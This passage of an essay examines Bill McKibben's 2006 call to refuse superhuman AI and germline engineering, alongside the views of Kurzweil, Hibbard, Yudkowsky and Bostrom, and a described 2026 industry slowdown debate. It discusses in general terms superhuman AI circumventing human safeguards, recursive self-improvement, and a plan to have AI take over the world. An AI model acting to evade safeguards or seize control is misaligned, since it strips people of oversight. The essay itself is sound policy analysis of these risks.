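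Kurzweil also doubted that anyone could ban a single field of technology. He said nanotechnology was where miniaturisation was heading in every industry, with the linear size of devices shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade. In *Promise and Peril* he quoted a passage on how the good and bad parts of modern technology depend on each other, then revealed that it was by Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed people in a bombing campaign against industrial society. Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski that the good and bad parts were entangled, but disagreed with him about whether the benefits were worth the risks.

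### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil accepted some bans. He favoured fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up only narrow, especially dangerous applications while the rest of the field continues. One of his examples was a ban on devices that carry their own codes for self-replication.

If a microscopic machine can assemble copies of itself and stores its own building instructions, as a bacterium does in its DNA, then one escaped machine can multiply for as long as it finds materials. In what the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture, the machine stores no instructions and must receive them from a secure central server. If something goes wrong, the operators stop transmitting and the copying stops. Manufacturers could still have machines that build machines, and an inspector could check whether a design breaks the rule against stored instructions.

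The example works because the dangerous feature can be separated from the useful one. That is much less clear with superhuman AI, since customers would pay for the same intelligence that McKibben objects to. There is also no obvious place to draw a line. The historian Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expected gradual, messy improvements that would blur the difference between specialised AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most kinds of mental work. Kurzweil himself warned in The Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* that each level of protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication; a machine cleverer than the people who designed its restrictions is the most obvious thing to exceed that level.

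Kurzweil's approach also has a political drawback, because alongside the narrow bans he wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, which he admitted would be hard to reconcile with privacy. He had told the 2001 audience that McKibben's choice would require a totalitarian government, but even a narrow ban requires somebody to look for violations if people can build the banned thing in secret. A broad ban on large AI projects might need less intrusion than a narrow one on small devices, if inspectors only had to watch data centres.

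### The slowdown debate of 2026

In September 2026, several of the people building the most powerful AI said they wanted to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had just left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

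Three days later, in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, McKibben (2026) gave the credit to citizens who had resisted data centres and to "a few kids in the AI industry" such as Coxon. He noted that nothing similar had happened in forty years of the climate fight. McKibben is not neutral, since his own organisation, Third Act, had joined the resistance. But Berkowitz also mentioned the unpopularity of data centres, along with public fear of AI and the approaching midterm elections, and suggested that the companies might be trying to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

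By April, according to The Nation (2026), some 100 communities in 14 American states had imposed moratoriums on building data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a six-month national one. These are refusals through ordinary democratic politics, unlike McKibben's Japanese and Chinese examples. But the communities refused data centres rather than the technology itself, and a developer can look for land elsewhere.

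The September statements weaken the inevitability claim in one respect, because they suggest that some of the leading builders race partly from fear of one another, and an agreement they could check might hold them back. But David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was a bid to have regulation written in their favour. Both companies did promise to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This would make an agreement easier to check, but would not by itself slow development.

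None of them proposed refusing the technology. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Altman said pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown altogether. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. This is a milder version of the inevitability claim, in which the most determined rival sets the minimum speed for everyone.

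Amodei's proposals for international agreement begin with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. This is close to fine-grained relinquishment, and it would not stop anyone from building superhuman AI. His most ambitious proposal is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. The limit resembles the ban on devices that carry their own codes, with human approval in place of the secure server. Amodei compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while letting each side keep a deterrent. A speed limit would delay superhuman AI and perhaps make its arrival safer, but would not prevent it.

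Days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in a post quoted by ABC News that the company would support international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Lehane also wanted shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. If governments and companies could agree on such measures, they would have something definite to write into a treaty, where Bess saw no clear line.

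Even a complete stop for safety reasons would differ from the refusal McKibben wants. Developers could start again once they had shown that the next step was safe, but his argument about meaning also applies to a safe superhuman machine.

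## How the talk was received, and the alternatives to refusal

Hardly anyone wrote about McKibben's talk in 2006. The live blogger whom Fight Aging! quoted is the only known listener who named him and described what he said. Other people who wrote about the day discussed other speakers or complained about the mood in the hall.

### The reports from the hall

The live blogger probably belonged to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. His post was the fifth in a series called "Singularity Summit LIVE!", and Science and Reason linked to a Responsible Nanotechnology series of the same name. According to WorldChanging's *Revolution in a Box* (2006), two volunteers, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, ran the center to help the planet get through the arrival of advanced nanotechnology safely. If one of them wrote the post, McKibben's critic worked on the dangers of a technology that McKibben wanted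 to refuse.

The blogger called McKibben's advice to aim to live, rather than to live forever, "a remarkably shallow platitude", because he saw nothing wrong with doing both. He also accused McKibben of attacking a straw man, since the futurists he knew cared as much about the present and other people as about technology. He was right that nobody has to choose between living and living forever. His defence of the futurists is weaker, because McKibben's argument is about what their technologies would do to human life, and people who care about others can still build something that harms them.

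Fight Aging! also quoted a post called "Singularity Summit Summary", whose writer complained that the largest applause went to "those with the most reactionary views", even at a technology event in Silicon Valley. This claim could be checked against the recordings. Lepre similarly wrote on Daily Kos that the reactionary attitude of many speakers and much of the audience had stunned him. Neither writer named the speakers. McKibben is an obvious candidate, but he was not the only critic on the programme. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist also on the programme, wrote in *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006) that Hofstadter had used original cartoons to refute Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds to computers.

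Lepre first attributed the mood to "luddite technophobia", then wondered whether that was unfair and compared the mood to the fear of nuclear power in the 1970s, which he thought had helped cause global warming. The nuclear comparison is a better objection to refusal than the name-calling. A society that refuses a technology keeps using the old one, which may be worse, and McKibben, as a climate campaigner, has particular reason to take that seriously. Lepre also hoped that nanotechnology would make food, shelter, clothing and medicine cheap enough for everyone to have what they needed. So he also favoured "enough", but thought people would need more technology to reach it.

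He did set the condition that the risk of disaster be "minuscule". Bostrom had told the same audience that he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from all causes at 25 per cent. Bostrom admitted that such figures were "grabbed from a hat", but the audience had just heard them and had some reason to be afraid.

*Science and Reason* singled out Kurzweil, Hofstadter and Thrun, although Thrun mostly described his laboratory's self-driving car and said little about the Singularity. It called for more rigour and more science, and left the question of whether the Singularity would be good or bad to "mere philosophers and op ed writers". That was McKibben's question, so his absence from the account may reflect the author's interests more than any opinion of the talk. A week after the summit, LaBlogga's *Seminal Singularity and AGI events* (2006) complained that the thinkers worked in isolation,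 shared no vocabulary and preferred theory to action. It didn't mention McKibben either.

Press coverage adds little. Science and Reason listed a San Francisco Chronicle article, and the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced its opening, but the article was a preview. Just after the event, Fight Aging! remarked that the mainstream media were apparently still writing it up.

### Looking for Kurzweil's reply

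If Kurzweil answered McKibben directly, he probably did so in his second appearance, the "Follow up", or in a panel discussion. MIRI has audio, but no transcripts, of the "Follow up" and two sessions of discussion and audience questions. Foresight Institute's *Reserve now for Summit with Drexler, Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Thiel, Jurvetson* announced that Thiel and Jurvetson would moderate a panel whose members were still to be decided. McKibben could have joined from Maine, since his video link was two-way.

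The closest thing to a reply in writing is a remark by Kurzweil, reported in another post that Fight Aging! quoted. He predicted that within fifteen years medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year. He said the real goal of life was to expand human knowledge, then added that communities hold people together and said, "I would like more time to partake of that". It is unclear when in the day he said this, or whether he had McKibben in mind. It still answers McKibben's view that people lacked company more than years, since Kurzweil wanted to live longer partly to have more time with other people.

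McKibben could point out that Americans came to have fewer close friends over the same half-century in which they gained years of life, so living longer doesn't by itself lead to more friendship. That is a fair warning about how most people would use the extra years, but a poor reason to deny those years to someone who would spend them with friends.

Kurzweil devoted a talk at the 2009 summit to answering his critics. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he began by saying that if everything was going to hell, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "will save us". He then turned to critics who say that computers can't do certain things. McKibben's objection is different because it assumes that the machines will work.

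### Hibbard's "total prohibition"

Hibbard's message, written before the talk, is the fullest written criticism of McKibben from around the summit. Hibbard thought that the new technologies, used correctly, could give all humans much better lives, and that banning them completely would be "shameful". He also thought it politically impossible to persuade all governments to ban them. He argued that people should stop trying to preserve the world exactly as it is and work out which values they want to preserve. They could then enjoy the benefits of technology that were compatible with those values.

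"Total prohibition" fairly describes what McKibben wanted for superhuman machines and germline engineering. But in the rest of genetics, he had already done roughly what Hibbard recommended. He had named a value, that parents should not design their children, and drawn a line that left most of medicine permitted. He also campaigns to replace fossil fuels, so he does not want to keep the world exactly as it is.

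Hibbard's political objection is more serious, but it also applies to his own proposal. He wanted governments to regulate intelligent machines, with treaties on intelligent weapons like those on nuclear, chemical and biological ones. He also wanted designers to make AI that has no motive to harm humans. If one country ignored that rule and built a dangerous superhuman AI, the rule would have failed just as a ban would. It might even be harder to enforce than a ban, because inspectors can see whether a large data centre is running, but they would have to understand how a machine works inside to determine its motives. The advantage of Hibbard's proposal is that governments would give up less by signing, because they could keep the benefits of AI.

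Hibbard and McKibben agreed more than Hibbard's tone suggests, as both wanted the public to decide. Hibbard feared that if a few people became radically more intelligent and kept their competitive instincts, they could create a society that the vast majority would not want. He thought regulation would need the support of a broad public movement, like the environmental and consumer safety movements. McKibben was the speaker best known for his part in the environmental movement.

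McKibben's position may even have helped Hibbard. The founder of Fight Aging! argued in his roundup that defending an extreme position shifts the middle ground towards it. He was writing about life extension, but regulation also looks moderate beside a demand for refusal. Unlike McKibben, Hibbard would allow a superhuman AI if its designers had made it safe.

Hibbard was puzzled that the organisers had not invited James Hughes, whom he considered the obvious person to argue for regulation. Hughes is one of the two enthusiasts for enhancement whom McKibben teased in his 2015 essay. He did speak at the next summit, in September 2007. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) called greater-than-human machine minds very likely within fifty years and said people had to take steps to keep them from threatening everyone else's welfare. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences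 Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) listed some of the questions that the 600 or so people at that summit discussed. These were about what would happen after somebody built a superhuman AI, such as whether it would keep humans as pets, turn the whole Earth into computing material or do something else. MIRI's list of talks from 2007 to 2012 does not include McKibben.

### Kurzweil and merging as a safeguard

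Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, like Hibbard, would have welcomed a safe superhuman AI, which McKibben would still refuse. They each shared some of his worries but disagreed with one another about what to do.

Kurzweil wanted to keep developing the technology and manage the dangers along the way. In *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion* (2006), he based the inevitability on the yearly doubling of the power of information technology, which in his view included biology. But such a trend only shows what happens while people keep paying for the research, not that they are unable to stop.

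Philosophy Now's *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil* describes how seriously Kurzweil took the risks. In one scenario from his book, tiny self-copying machines designed to eat bacteria mutate, start eating every kind of cell and wipe out the biosphere within weeks. Kurzweil trusted careful planning to prevent such accidents. He also favoured fine-grained relinquishment, so he and McKibben agreed that people should leave some things unbuilt.

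Hibbard and Kurzweil disagreed most sharply about AI itself. Hibbard quoted Kurzweil's view that no purely technical safeguard would work, because a greater intelligence "will always find a way to circumvent" the measures of a lesser one. Kurzweil trusted instead in merging with AI, which would be embedded in human bodies and brains and would reflect human values "because it will be us". Hibbard replied that the values of some humans have caused other humans a great deal of misery. McKibben's objection is more fundamental. He opposes the merger itself because it would turn humanity into something else, which is the loss he wants to prevent.

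Artificial blood cells are a small example of the same disagreement. At the summit, Kurzweil cited efforts to create them by the late 2020s and said they would let people sprint for fifteen minutes without getting winded. He presented this as a benefit, but it is close to the drug that would have spoiled McKibben's marathon.

### Yudkowsky and AI that is safe by design

Yudkowsky was much less confident than Kurzweil that things would turn out well. He told the Chronicle that superhuman AI could be "very, very good if we get it right" and very, very bad otherwise. According to Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), his summit talk dealt with recursive self-improvement by an AI with access to its own source code. People also learn and invent better tools, but they have never rewritten their own brains. An AI that could rewrite itself might get better at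 improving itself.

If the first improvement takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, each taking half as long as the one before, they all arrive within two years, however many there are. In practice, physical limits would stop the process at some point. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the cleverer versions may need just as long as the earlier ones, and then there is no explosion. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of adding to it.

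If the intelligence explosion is fast, people will have little chance to correct the AI's aims once it begins. Yudkowsky therefore worked on "friendly AI", meaning AI whose aims are good for people from the start. Friendly AI is also a possible answer to Kurzweil's point about safeguards, because an AI whose aims do not include harming anyone has no reason to get around them.

McKibben could accept most of this reasoning. It even strengthens his case for deciding early, since a society that waits until it can see an intelligence explosion may decide too late. But Yudkowsky was asking how to build the machine well, whereas McKibben opposed building it at all.

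They also differed about who should decide. Hibbard, an opponent of Yudkowsky's institute, believed that it meant to create AI first and have it take over the world before governments could react. He thought the plan very unlikely to succeed. If it succeeded, a small group would have made the choice that McKibben wanted to leave to politics, and no later vote could undo it.

### Bostrom and the risk of stopping

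Bostrom used his talk to explain existential risk, which he defined as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He argued that people are bad at thinking about harm on this scale. In one experiment, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so the number of birds made almost no difference.

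Bostrom's list of existential disasters included sudden extinction, for example through a badly programmed superintelligence, and a gradual disaster in which people use their growing power to modify themselves unwisely. The end might be "totally dehumanized, while each little step might have seemed attractive". This warning resembles McKibben's own argument. It also helps him with the problem of small steps that the reversal test raised, because it gives a reason to choose a stopping point in advance even if no single step is clearly the mistake.

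But Bostrom also listed "crunches", in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses its chance to develop into "post-humanity", his term for the flourishing that civilisation might one day attain. One of his examples was a misguided world government, or some other stable social order, that stops technological progress. If McKibben's refusal lasted forever, Bostrom would therefore have to count it as an existential catastrophe, in the same broad class as extinction. The two men also disagreed about death. Bostrom suggested that ageing might belong on his chart of risks because it will kill everyone alive unless people solve it, while McKibben thought mortality gave life much of its meaning.

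Bostrom's classification assumes that the post-human future would be valuable, which McKibben denies, so it does not refute him. It also applies only to a permanent loss. People who refuse a technology can usually change their minds, as Japan's rulers did about guns, so a refusal becomes a crunch only if something prevents later generations from reversing it. Building a superhuman AI might be much harder to reverse.

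Bostrom said that nobody really knew what should be done, and that ideas that seem good sometimes increase the risk. He suggested research on existential risks, institutions to bring scholars and policymakers together, and specific precautions such as disease surveillance, asteroid tracking and work on friendly AI. He recommended neither refusal nor regulation of AI. Hibbard had hoped that he would speak explicitly about regulating intelligent machines, but he did not. McKibben could support nearly everything on Bostrom's list, but not friendly AI research meant to lead to a superhuman machine.
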